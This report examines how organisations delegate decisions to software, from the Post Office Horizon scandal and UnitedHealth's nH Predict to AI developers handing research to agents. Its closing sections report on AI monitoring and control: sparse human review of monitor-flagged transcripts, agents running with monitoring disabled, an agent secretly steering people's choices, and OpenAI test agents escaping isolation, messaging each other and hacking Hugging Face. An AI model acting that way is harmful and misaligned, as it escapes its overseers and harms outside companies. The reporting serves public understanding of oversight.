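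Subpostmasters, who are mostly self-employed, run many branches of the Post Office, a company owned by the British state. From around 2000, they had to keep their accounts on Horizon, a computer system operated by the Japanese company Fujitsu. When Horizon recorded more money than a branch held, the Post Office expected the subpostmaster to make up the shortfall and often treated it as evidence of a crime.

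The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers* reports that roughly 1,000 subpostmasters were wrongly prosecuted. The BBC reports that one of them was Jo Hamilton, whose branch in the Hampshire village of South Warnborough showed a shortfall of £36,000. Her prosecution began in 2006, and she pleaded guilty to false accounting, although she had stolen nothing.

People at the Post Office decided whom to prosecute, but the case rested on Horizon's reports that money was missing. The software therefore had much more influence in practice than its formal role as a bookkeeping tool suggested.

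A subpostmaster who disputed the figure could see her own branch's totals but could not inspect the system that produced them. Fujitsu and the Post Office held the records that might have revealed a fault. English courts also presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it was not. When the Court of Appeal overturned Hamilton's conviction and 38 others in April 2021, it found that the Post Office had treated a shortfall shown by an unreliable system as a certain loss and had left the accused to prove there was none.

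Each subpostmaster also knew mainly about her own branch, while the Post Office received complaints from many branches and was far better placed to notice a pattern. It could have suspended prosecutions, looked for faults common to several branches, or asked why so many people who had passed its checks had apparently started stealing after it installed new software.

The Post Office's current chair, Nigel Railton, accepts that it did not listen. "Lots of people made choices over two decades", Railton wrote in *We apologise unreservedly*, and those choices caused serious harm. This explanation is more candid than blaming the computer, but it does not identify the people or their choices.

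A public inquiry led by a retired judge, Sir Wyn Williams, has been trying to establish this. It has held 226 days of hearings, taken oral evidence from 298 witnesses and reviewed more than 270,000 documents, according to the law firm HJA's *Volume 1 of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's Report*. In July 2025, it published the first volume of its final report, which covers the scandal's human impact and compensation.

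In that volume, Williams was satisfied that senior employees, and some less senior ones, "knew or at the least should have known" that Horizon was capable of errors, as quoted in Neighbourhood Retailer's *Official inquiry finds Post Office scandal had “disastrous impact on victims”*. He said they had been very reluctant to accept this when giving evidence. If he is right, Horizon did not create the kind of responsibility gap Matthias described, because some people knew or should have known that it could make errors, and the Post Office controlled whether to prosecute.

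The first volume officially records what Hamilton and the others suffered, but it does not settle which named people were to blame. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025) lists the Post Office's culture and the role of the government departments that oversaw it among the inquiry's other themes. The inquiry must give people a reasonable opportunity to respond before criticizing them in a report, according to *Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry*, a law blog post by ObiterJ (2025). In July 2026, a year after the first volume was published, the inquiry's home page was still announcing that volume. Twenty years after Hamilton's prosecution, she and the others were still waiting for an official account of who was responsible.

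A court can quash a conviction, and in 2024 Parliament passed a law that quashed hundreds more at once. Compensation has been harder to settle. Williams, the chair of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, made 19 recommendations on it, according to the inquiry's *Chair calls for swift action to deliver full and fair compensation* (2025). One was that the government and the Post Office should agree on what "full and fair" compensation means. Both had repeatedly promised it, so the people deciding on offers had been applying a standard that had no agreed definition.

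Money cannot make up for some of the harm. Scottish Local Retailer's *Report calls for urgent action on Post Office Horizon scandal* reports links between the scandal and at least 13 suicides, and quotes Williams on lost homes, bankruptcies and broken marriages.

Horizon was ordinary accounting software that followed rules written by programmers and did not learn from data. The problem of companies trusting a system over the people it affects is therefore older than AI, and it could recur with something as simple as a spreadsheet. Subpostmasters could not challenge Horizon's figures because they did not hold the records and the Post Office chose to believe the system over them.

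### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

UnitedHealth sells Medicare Advantage plans, the private version of the US public health insurance for older people. Many of its members need nursing or rehabilitation after a hospital stay, and the company decides how long to pay for it. Its subsidiary naviHealth built nH Predict, which predicts how many days of care a patient will need by comparing them with a database of about six million other patients. This description comes from *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of health insurers.

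In November 2023, the estate of a patient, Gene Lokken, and others sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota. Unlike in the other two cases, no regulator or inquiry has made findings on the central question of whether software made the decisions, and the evidence is mostly the two sides' claims. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) sets out the company's position. *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) explains how the patients calculate their losses. The most detailed recent ruling is the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026).

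| Question | The patients' claim | UnitedHealth's position | The court's decision so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided when to stop paying? | nH Predict, in place of doctors | The tool does not make coverage decisions | None; the parties can argue this later |
| Did the company break its contracts? | Yes, because they promised decisions by "clinical services staff" and "physicians" | Denies it | The claim can go ahead, but the judge dismissed most of the others |
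| What happened to Gene Lokken? | An algorithm ended his cover after about 19 days, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died | Admits his fractures, the appeals on his behalf and that it did not cover his care after the denial; disputes most of the rest | None |
| What did members lose? | They overpaid for their insurance, or else lost benefits they were owed | Denies all liability, and argues that its premiums were rates filed with a regulator | UnitedHealth may use the filed-rate defense |

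The litigation may reveal who, if anyone, chose to delegate decisions to nH Predict. In March 2026, the court ordered UnitedHealth to identify who designed, approved and introduced the tool, and to hand over documents on the savings the company expected in this kind of care. UnitedHealth did not have to disclose the tool's source code, data or rules. This seems sensible in a dispute about delegation, because the memos and targets are more likely than the code to show whether the company meant the tool to replace doctors.

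Many people could in principle have stopped a wrong denial. UnitedHealth told the court that thousands of its doctors and care coordinators had taken part in decisions to issue notices ending coverage. It also has an internal AI Review Board, and the court ordered the company to name the board's members and produce their reviews of nH Predict.

Whether these employees had any real freedom to disagree is disputed. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, internal naviHealth documents set a 2023 target of keeping patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the tool predicted, and staff who missed it risked discipline. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. A coordinator could hardly have used her own judgment if the company enforced this target for each patient, but she would have had much more room if it was a loose average across many patients. The court has ordered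 UnitedHealth to produce documents on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the coordinators, and these may settle the question.

The most widely quoted figure in the case, a "90% error rate", comes from the patients' complaint, which alleges that about 90% of appealed denials were reversed and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. The share of appeals that succeed is not an error rate, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case.

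The reversal rate can be far higher than the error rate, as with our hypothetical insurer. Of its software's 20,000 refusals, 2,000 are wrong, an error rate of 10%. If 0.2% of the refused customers appeal and 36 of those 40 appeals succeed, the reversal rate is 90%, but the appeals correct only 36 of the 2,000 wrong refusals. A high reversal rate combined with few appeals is therefore a reason to examine the denials that nobody appealed, but by itself it is weak evidence of how many were wrong.

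HEALTH CARE un-covered reports official figures that also show high reversal rates. Federal investigators found that insurers eventually approved about 95% of the denied nursing-home stays that patients appealed, and 97% of those that naviHealth had processed. Across all Medicare Advantage insurers and all kinds of care in 2023, patients appealed about 12% of 3.2 million denied requests for prior approval, and over 80% of those appeals succeeded, so insurers reversed more than 300,000 denials. Frequent reversals are not unique to nH Predict, and the small gap between 95% and 97% is poor evidence that the tool was worse than other methods.

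A Senate investigation reported in October 2024 that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This comparison over time is stronger evidence that the change in process mattered, but UnitedHealth brought in a new subsidiary and a new tool together, so it is unclear how much of the increase the tool caused. The court cited the figure when deciding which documents were relevant, and has not ruled on what caused the increase.

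As of early October 2026, the case had not reached trial, and the court had not decided whether the patients could sue on behalf of all affected members. The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May, gave the patients until 31 December to ask for this and scheduled the case to be ready for trial in December 2027. In September, the court's *Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the patients until 14 October to disclose their experts and required both sides to propose extensions to the other deadlines, so those dates will probably change. No court has held UnitedHealth or anyone who works there liable over nH Predict, though shareholders are suing the company's directors and officers separately, in the *Verified Amended Shareholder Derivative Complaint* (2026).

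The delay matters because the patients are old and ill. In July 2026, their lawyers filed *Plaintiffs’ Unopposed Motion for Substitution of Parties* (2026) to replace William Hull with the executors of his estate. Estates now represent five of the eight patients named in the case.

### How much investigators can learn from a failure

A detailed investigation can uncover a mechanism that few researchers would have thought to test, such as what happens when a company reuses a flag that once controlled abandoned code. One well-documented case can also disprove a general assumption. The Knight Capital case showed that restoring the previous version of a company's software is not always safe, and that employees who see a problem on a screen may be unable to stop it.

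A company cannot use these cases to estimate how likely it is to suffer the same failure. Investigators studied Knight and the Post Office because something had gone badly wrong there. Other brokers may have had old code and no halt procedure but never had an accident, so nobody wrote a report about them. Knight's router handled at least 1% of all trading in US-listed shares, so it must have processed a great many orders correctly. Failures that do minor harm to a few customers are also less likely to attract a public inquiry, however common they are.

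Nobody at Knight had told the recipients of the 97 e-mails that such messages might matter, so the warnings were less clear at the time than they look in hindsight. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the accident. This is very plausible, since a second technician would only have had to compare eight servers. But it is a judgment about what would have happened, and it does not show how many errors such checks catch in general.

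These cases do not show that people would have done better. People also place mistaken trading orders and deny valid claims. We would need to know how many mistakes people made doing the same work before blaming the software for all of the harm.

### Who bore the loss

Money can repair some of these failures much better than others. A company that loses money in the market can raise new capital or find a buyer. A court can overturn a conviction but cannot give back the years someone spent as a convicted thief. An insurer can refund a family that paid for care, but a patient who went home too early because nobody could pay has lost the chance to recover in a nursing home.

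The time it took to respond varied even more. Knight stopped the router after 45 minutes, and the regulator settled with it 14 months later. Hamilton's prosecution began in 2006, and the court cleared her in 2021. Lokken received care in 2022, and a trial in December 2027 would come more than five years later.

This is partly because a runaway trading system is easy to see, while a false shortfall looks like theft and a wrong denial looks like a routine medical judgment. Knight was also losing its own money. The Post Office collected money from subpostmasters when Horizon showed a false shortfall, so the error did not appear as a loss in its accounts. If the patients are right, UnitedHealth saved money each time it wrongly ended someone's care.

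Our insurer is in the same position as UnitedHealth. A wrong payment costs it money, so the finance department will sooner or later notice. A wrong refusal makes the month's results look slightly better, so the insurer has to look for wrong refusals deliberately, and the person who does this should not have a bonus that depends on keeping payouts low.

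## Field evidence on restoring human work after automation

If the insurer's system starts refusing valid claims, the company needs handlers who can still judge claims without it, and it needs enough of them. There is little evidence from real workplaces on either point. The best data on skills come from doctors who examine the bowel, and the best-known cases of companies bringing people back are in customer service.

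### Doctors who worked with and without AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera on a flexible tube to check the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can now mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) examined whether doctors who regularly use such a system find fewer adenomas when it is off.

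Four Polish centers introduced the AI in November and December 2021. They were taking part in a trial that switched it on or off by date, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the roughly three months before its introduction with those done in the three months after, also without AI, leaving out the first 100 examinations at each center. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

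Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies (226 of 795) before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of those done without AI afterwards (145 of 648). This is a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower.

Giving staff some cases to handle by themselves may not be enough to preserve their skills. The Polish doctors did nearly half of their examinations without AI after it was introduced, but their detection rate in those examinations still fell. The insurer therefore can't assume that a few unaided files a week will maintain its handlers' skills.

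The study also shows why a company should measure its staff's performance before it automates. After AI was introduced, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with it, about 3 points more than in examinations without it. That comparison alone would suggest that AI raised detection. But the rate with AI was lower than the rate in the months before its introduction, although that difference was not statistically significant.

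### Other explanations for the fall

A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the AI from that of other changes that winter. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on 1 January 2022, and the centers used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggested that the heavier workload could have lowered detection.

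The extra patients partly filled places that screening had left empty, so the doctors may not have been much busier overall, which weakens this objection. A change in the kind of patient is harder to rule out, because the reason for the examination was unknown in 37% of cases and the adjustment could not fully account for such a change.

Chance may also explain part of the decline. Detection fell most at the two centers that started with the highest rates, as one would expect if those high rates were partly luck. Budzyń and colleagues also had no data on how long the doctors spent looking, which might have shown whether they hurried.

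Osmani doubted that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues similarly suggest that people who get used to support become less motivated and focused without it. If so, the insurer's handlers might recover fairly quickly once the software is turned off, since habits of attention should return faster than lost knowledge.

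### Contrary results from Norway and Japan

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before AI, with AI and after its removal. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. The Norwegian researchers counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters, which a doctor can judge on the spot, whereas a laboratory has to confirm an adenoma.

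| Doctors | Detection before AI | With AI | Without AI, after its introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4%, on days when the AI was off |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2%, after its removal |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3%, after its removal |

Neither Norwegian group did significantly worse after the AI was removed, but the trial cannot rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval is compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase, so their results are weak evidence.

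Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline may be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days while the Norwegians had stopped. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegians may never have relied much on the AI, since they found no more polyps with it than before. Some of them may have disliked the tool and hardly used it, which would have left them little to unlearn.

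A Japanese study makes the timing explanation less convincing. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) covers a hospital that had AI in half of its examination rooms from 2021 to 2023. The doctors worked in both kinds of room, much as the Polish doctors alternated between days, yet their adenoma detection without AI did not decline. However, three years is long enough for ordinary learning to hide a loss. In *Reply to Henry and East* (February 2026), the Japanese researchers wrote that studies of skill loss vary too much for definitive conclusions.

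Training may matter too. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that doctors who trained with AI did better in their later colonoscopies, but the study included only six doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss in only one study, the Polish one.

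AI may weaken people's unaided work within months, but nobody has yet shown this reliably. The doctors in these studies also delegated fairly little. They still guided the camera, watched the screen and removed what they found, and the AI only pointed things out, whereas the insurer's software reads the file, decides the claim and pays it. A handler who has settled no claims for three years has lost far more practice than any of these doctors, so the medical results probably understate her difficulties.

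### Klarna

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, introduced a customer service assistant built on OpenAI's technology in 2024. It soon claimed that the assistant did the work of 700 human agents, and paused hiring for more than a year. In May 2025, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, decided to hire people again. Ivanova (2025), in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*, reports that he said the original plan had given too much weight to cost, resulting in "lower quality". He promised that customers would always be able to reach a person.

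The change was much smaller than the headlines implied. Klarna had two new freelance agents at the time, in a pilot that let them choose their own hours and paid at least 400 kronor (about $41), presumably per hour. The company still did not replace employees who left, and a spokesperson told Ivanova that Klarna was "very much still AI-first". On the third-quarter 2025 earnings call, Siemiatkowski said that the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million, according to CX Dive (2025). Klarna reported in its fourth-quarter results that its headcount had fallen by 49% since the end of 2022.

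Klarna therefore left the work with its assistant but promised that customers could reach a person instead. The insurer could similarly keep its software but let any customer ask for a handler.

This was relatively easy because Klarna had never stopped offering human support. It still outsourced work to "a few thousand human agents", according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*, and Siemiatkowski hoped that the new freelancers would eventually replace them. Gergely Orosz, a technology writer, tested the assistant in 2024 and found that it quickly passed him to human support.

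Klarna does not appear to have published the cost of the change, but its reported savings allow a rough estimate. According to The Information, Klarna's filing for a stock market listing credited the assistant with saving $39 million in 2024 by doing the work of more than 800 people, or nearly $49,000 per person. At that rate, a hundred extra agents would cost about $5 million a year, which Klarna could afford while keeping the rest of the savings.

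### Commonwealth Bank of Australia

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank told its employees' union that it would cut 90 jobs, including 45 in customer service that it planned to replace with a voice bot, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. The bank claimed the technology had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains* reports that staff said calls were rising, managers were offering overtime and team leaders were answering phones.

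Even the bank's own figure of 2,000 calls a week looks too small to justify cutting 45 jobs. It works out to about 44 calls per person each week, or nine per working day, which is hardly a full day's work unless the calls were very long.

The union took a dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. In August, before the tribunal ruled, the bank withdrew the 45 cuts and told Information Age that it had made an "error" in declaring the roles redundant. People Matters' *Commonwealth Bank of Australia reverses plan to cut 45 customer service roles* reports that the bank apologized and let the workers choose whether to stay, move to another job at the bank or leave. The bank made the decision under pressure from the union and its members, who also supplied the evidence.

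Commonwealth Bank reversed the 45 call centre job cuts within weeks, when it could still offer the workers their own jobs back, so it did not need to recruit or train replacements. It did not announce that it was withdrawing the voice bot. The bank gave no figure for the cost, which apart from overtime and management time was probably mostly wages it had hoped to save. Julia Angrisano, the union's national secretary, said in The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs* that the workers had spent weeks not knowing whether they could pay their bills.

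The bank measured the wrong thing, or measured too early. Managers believed they could do without 45 people because of a claimed fall in calls, while the people answering the phones could see that they were short-staffed. Before approving each round of cuts, the insurer's head of claims should ask the remaining handlers about their workload and compare their answers with the supplier's figures.

### Zillow

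From 2018, the US property website Zillow bought houses from their owners, made light repairs and resold them through its Zillow Offers division. Algorithms helped set the offers by forecasting what each house would sell for some months later. On 2 November 2021, chief executive Rich Barton announced that Zillow would close the division because house prices had proved far harder to forecast than the company had expected.

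Zillow wrote down the value of its houses by about $304 million in the third quarter of 2021 because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for. It forecast a further loss of $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter and planned to cut about 25% of its workforce over the following quarters.

Zillow could stop making offers immediately, but it already owned thousands of houses and had agreed to buy more. It had committed to each purchase before it knew whether the forecast behind it was right. An insurer that stops a faulty system has the same problem, on a smaller scale, with claims it has already overpaid. A cap on the number of houses Zillow held at any time would have limited the loss but slowed its growth.

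Because Zillow earned most of its profit from advertising by estate agents, it could also give up buying houses altogether instead of finding people to price them. The insurer has promised its customers that it will settle their claims, so a person or an algorithm has to do the work. Zillow's exit shows that a company can withdraw an algorithm's authority at great expense, but it doesn't show whether people could have taken over.

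### What helped and what hindered

Keeping staff made the clearest difference. Commonwealth Bank still had the people it wanted back, and Klarna still had outsourced agents. Ivanova mentions McDonald's failed attempt to take drive-through orders with AI, which the company ended after three years. Its restaurants presumably still had employees who could take an order. None of these companies had to rebuild a department from nothing, so we can learn little from them about an insurer that has let 50 of its 60 handlers go.

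A delay in restoring human work seems to matter mainly because of what happens during it. After a few weeks, Commonwealth Bank's workforce was still almost intact. Klarna waited over a year but could still add people because others did similar work on its behalf. Each month that Zillow kept buying houses, it acquired more that it might have to sell at a loss.

The cases offer only weak evidence on suppliers. Klarna relied on OpenAI for its assistant, but it kept the assistant and so never had to test whether it could leave OpenAI. Its outsourcing firms arguably made it easier to return to human work, since they kept human agents available. A contract with an outside claims firm could provide part of the insurer's fallback capacity, as long as the firm has not automated the same work with the same software.

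Public commitments made a change of course awkward to describe, though they did not prevent it. In February 2025, Siemiatkowski said that AI could already do all the jobs that people do. Three months later, Klarna presented its human agents as the future of support while insisting that it remained an AI-first company. Competition adds to the difficulty. In an IBM survey of 2,000 chief executives, which Ivanova also reports, 64% said that the risk of falling behind led them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understood the value. A chief executive who has automated to keep up with rivals may find it hard to tell investors that she is restoring human work.

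### The reversals nobody hears about

These cases became known partly because someone had a reason to publicize them. The union at Commonwealth Bank wanted to claim a victory, and Klarna wanted customers to know that they could reach a person. Zillow, as a listed company, had to tell its investors about a loss of that size. A company that rehires ten people after a disappointing pilot has no such reason to publicize it.

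A company that tries to restore human work and fails has less reason to publicize the attempt than one that succeeds. It may keep using a system it no longer trusts, hire slowly, or accept longer waits, and outsiders will see only poor service. Suppose 100 companies try to restore human work and 60 succeed. If half of the successes but only one in twenty of the failures become public, the public record will contain 30 successes and two failures. Readers would conclude that about 94% of attempts succeed, when the true figure is 60%.

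Newspapers also distort the record in the other direction, because a company that reverses an ambitious AI plan makes a better story than one whose system works. The known cases therefore cannot be used to estimate how often companies regret automating or succeed in restoring human work. No company seems to have restored human work in 2026 and published comparable figures.

Regulators could fill part of this gap. Financial companies in the EU must already test their plans for leaving important technology suppliers. Regulators could collect the results and publish how many tests failed, how long the exits took, and whether people or another supplier's software took over the work.

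## AI developers that delegate their own research to AI agents

AI developers have probably delegated more of their own work to AI agents than any other companies. They use these agents to write software, run experiments and check the results. Outsiders know about this mainly from figures the developers choose to publish.

Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, collected these figures in November 2026. They work at Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for dangerous behavior, and "handoff" is their name for a developer's gradual delegation of its research and development to AI agents. They divide it into three parts:

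- In execution, agents write research code, prepare training data and score the answers of models in training.
- In review, agents check the work of other agents and watch them for harmful behavior.
- In decision-making, agents choose which questions to study and which experiments to run, and approve steps that are costly or hard to reverse, such as releasing a model.

Handoff is complete when agents do all of this without human involvement. Pistillo and colleagues worry about complete handoff because developers cannot yet reliably make a model pursue the goals they intend, or tell from tests whether it does. A research agent with the wrong goals could help train and test the next model, and might pass those goals on without anyone noticing, whereas the insurer's claims system has no part in designing its replacement.

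Apollo Research (2026) announced in January that it was building a product to monitor AI agents, so it stands to benefit commercially if people worry about weak monitoring. But most of the figures in the report come from the developers' own documents.

### What the published figures count

Anthropic stated in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that its Claude models had written more than 90% of the code added to its staff's shared codebase. In June, the figure was 80%, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

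Who wrote the code is a poor measure of who did the thinking, because Claude counts as the author even when an engineer specifies a program in detail and sends it back three times. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but Kwa (2026), a researcher at the evaluation organization METR, warns that more code does not mean equally more research. Kwa estimates that coding agents have more than doubled a researcher's output if the code is as good and as concise as before. According to Globaia's summary, METR assesses that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did before late 2025, mainly because AI helps its researchers.

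Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a post from September 2026, measures how much of the company's AI research and development Claude leads. It uses a scale by the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and that none of the work had reached AL5.

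Anthropic also reports that more than 90% of its research work is at AL3 or above. This figure is separate from the share of code. It includes the 26% of the work that Claude leads, so Claude collaborates on at least another 64%.

Anthropic measured all this itself, using its own models to rate the work from Slack messages and other internal records. Whether Claude led a task or collaborated on it depends on how closely someone supervised, but a Slack thread may show the request and the result without the hour of correction in between. Developers also use different measures. OpenAI reported in November that its research organization used 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each human workday, which is not comparable with Anthropic's 26%.

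Anthropic reported that an automated monitor checks every agent action on its most-used internal platform before the action takes effect. In August, the monitor examined more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000. A second monitor later reads transcripts of what the agents did and flags roughly 100,000 a week. Other AI systems filter these, and people read about 50. Pistillo and colleagues trace this last figure to Anthropic's *Risk Report: August 2026*.

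People therefore read about one in 2,000 of the flagged transcripts. Since the monitor flags one or two transcripts per thousand, Pistillo and colleagues calculate that the platform produces 50 to 100 million transcripts a week and that people read at most one in a million of them. A document from March 2026 implies that between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 sessions of OpenAI's coding agents went on to further review.

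These fractions cover only dedicated safety review. Engineers also read code before they merge it, and somebody approves the results of work that Claude leads. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, so people must still be reviewing code.

Anthropic's method of choosing the 50 transcripts is more worrying than the small number. Reviewers see the cases that AI systems rank highest, which is sensible for finding problems the monitors can detect but reveals little about the ones they miss. Choosing 50 at random would not solve this. If one transcript in a thousand contained a serious problem, there would be at least 50,000 such transcripts a week, but a random 50 would include one in only about one week in twenty. Anthropic acknowledges that it has not extensively evaluated the human review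 or the summaries reviewers rely on, and no developer has published a test of whether reviewers catch deliberately planted errors.

### Why the remaining human steps get more expensive

Pistillo and colleagues argue that developers will find it harder and harder to justify the human steps that remain. They rely on Amdahl's law, which the computer engineer Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967. If human steps take up a share h of a project's time, and automation makes everything else s times as fast, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of:

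1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

However fast the machines get, this can never exceed 1/h. Suppose a research project takes 80 days of work and 20 days of human review:

| Speed of the work | Days of work | Days of review | Total days | Time saved by dropping the review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 80 | 20 | 100 | 20% |
| 10 times as fast | 8 | 20 | 28 | 71% |
| 100 times as fast | 0.8 | 20 | 20.8 | 96% |

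The review takes 20 days in every row. Before automation, a company that dropped it would finish projects 1.25 times as fast. Once the rest of the work is ten times as fast, dropping it would make projects 3.5 times as fast, so a manager who defends the review has to turn down a much larger gain. The pressure to drop it is greatest if rivals are making the same calculation and each company believes an early lead could become permanent.

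Some evidence suggests that agents already spend much of their time waiting for people. Anthropic's *How Employment is Changing at Anthropic* (October 2026) found that Claude sessions are idle about 80% of the time, until a person responds. If waiting were the only obstacle, removing it would make each session about five times as fast. But an idle session costs little, and an engineer can run several at once, so research can continue while one session is idle.

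Computing power can also slow a project, and Pistillo and colleagues themselves describe it as a limit on AI progress. Suppose the project in the table also needs 60 days of computing that no agent can shorten. With the other work ten times as fast, the project takes 88 days, and dropping the review saves only 23% of that time.

The argument also includes the time a review takes but leaves out the time it can save, since a developer that finds a serious fault after training may have to stop for longer than the review would have taken. A developer could also keep people for a few consequential decisions and automate the rest. According to The Decoder, Anthropic believes it is on the path to one of its future scenarios, in which people keep control of direction and a company of 100 does the work of 10,000 or more. Amdahl's law explains why companies will be tempted to remove people, but it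 doesn't establish that they will do so.

### What people still decide

Developers reply that people still make the important decisions. OpenAI wrote in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that "people still set our research priorities". Pistillo and colleagues agree that decision-making is the least advanced part of the handoff to AI, and that senior staff and safety committees still decide whether to release a model.

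Their summary nevertheless warns that companies are increasingly handing off safety assessments and deployment decisions, and cites the 26% figure as evidence. The figure does not support this, because a person still supervises the tasks Claude leads and approves the results, and completing a research task is different from authorizing a release.

There is reason to doubt that people will keep their authority over this research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a project in which agents designed every experiment and people did nothing meaningful except set the direction. Agents can also shape decisions that people formally make. In an Anthropic trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, people chose the option their AI agent had secretly been told to favor in 86% of cases. Anthropic disclosed in a November filing for its stock market listing that it was considering requiring human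 approval for certain decisions, but it has not specified which.

The developers also reply, correctly, that AI monitors can cover volumes that people cannot. A person reading one transcript a minute for 40 hours a week would get through 2,400, so reading 50 million in a week would take nearly 21,000 people. Without AI monitors, most agent activity would realistically go unmonitored.

Monitors work only where a company runs them, and they can have the same blind spots as the agents they watch. OpenAI reports monitoring "most" settings in which it uses its frontier models, and has disclosed that agents launched some work with monitoring disabled. At Anthropic, models attacked real outside systems during security tests. The office of US Rep. Casar noted in a letter that the earliest of these incidents, in April 2026, went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its test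 transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

### What OpenAI knew before the attack on Hugging Face

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. It ran the models as agents in an environment it believed was isolated, and turned off the safeguards it uses in commercial products. The agents also ran without the systems that automatically review and block risky actions, according to Metz and Stone in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*.

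By 26 May, agents had reached the open internet and an internal team had noticed. OpenAI blocked that access, but agents kept finding other ways out during May and June, according to Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach*. In early July, their heavy use of a shared internal system caused an outage. The managers who handled the outage did not know that agents had been using the system to exchange messages, or why that mattered.

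From 11 to 13 July, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* (Satter, Seetharaman and Cai) reports that OpenAI realized its own agent was responsible only after 16 July, when Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI system had attacked it. The two companies first spoke about the attack around 20 July, and OpenAI disclosed its role the next day. The account relies partly on unnamed sources, and an OpenAI spokeswoman said it contained "several inaccuracies" without identifying them.

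OpenAI's staff had detected the problem in May and had the power to stop the tests, but in July they had no way to get one team's knowledge to the people dealing with the outage. By the time the company understood what its agents had done, the attack was over and the victim had contained it. OpenAI has conceded that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", though it adds that this is clearer in hindsight. Hindsight is a weaker excuse for OpenAI than for Knight Capital, whose staff had ignored obscure e-mails, because people at OpenAI had seen agents escape.

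Outside reviewers did not examine why OpenAI's response in May was insufficient. OpenAI asked the research organizations METR and Redwood Research to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The company's own Safety and Security Committee oversaw its internal review, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026).

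After the attack, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). OpenAI was still delaying the release of its Astra model on 26 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) reports that the company stopped external security tests and paused its riskier training for several weeks.

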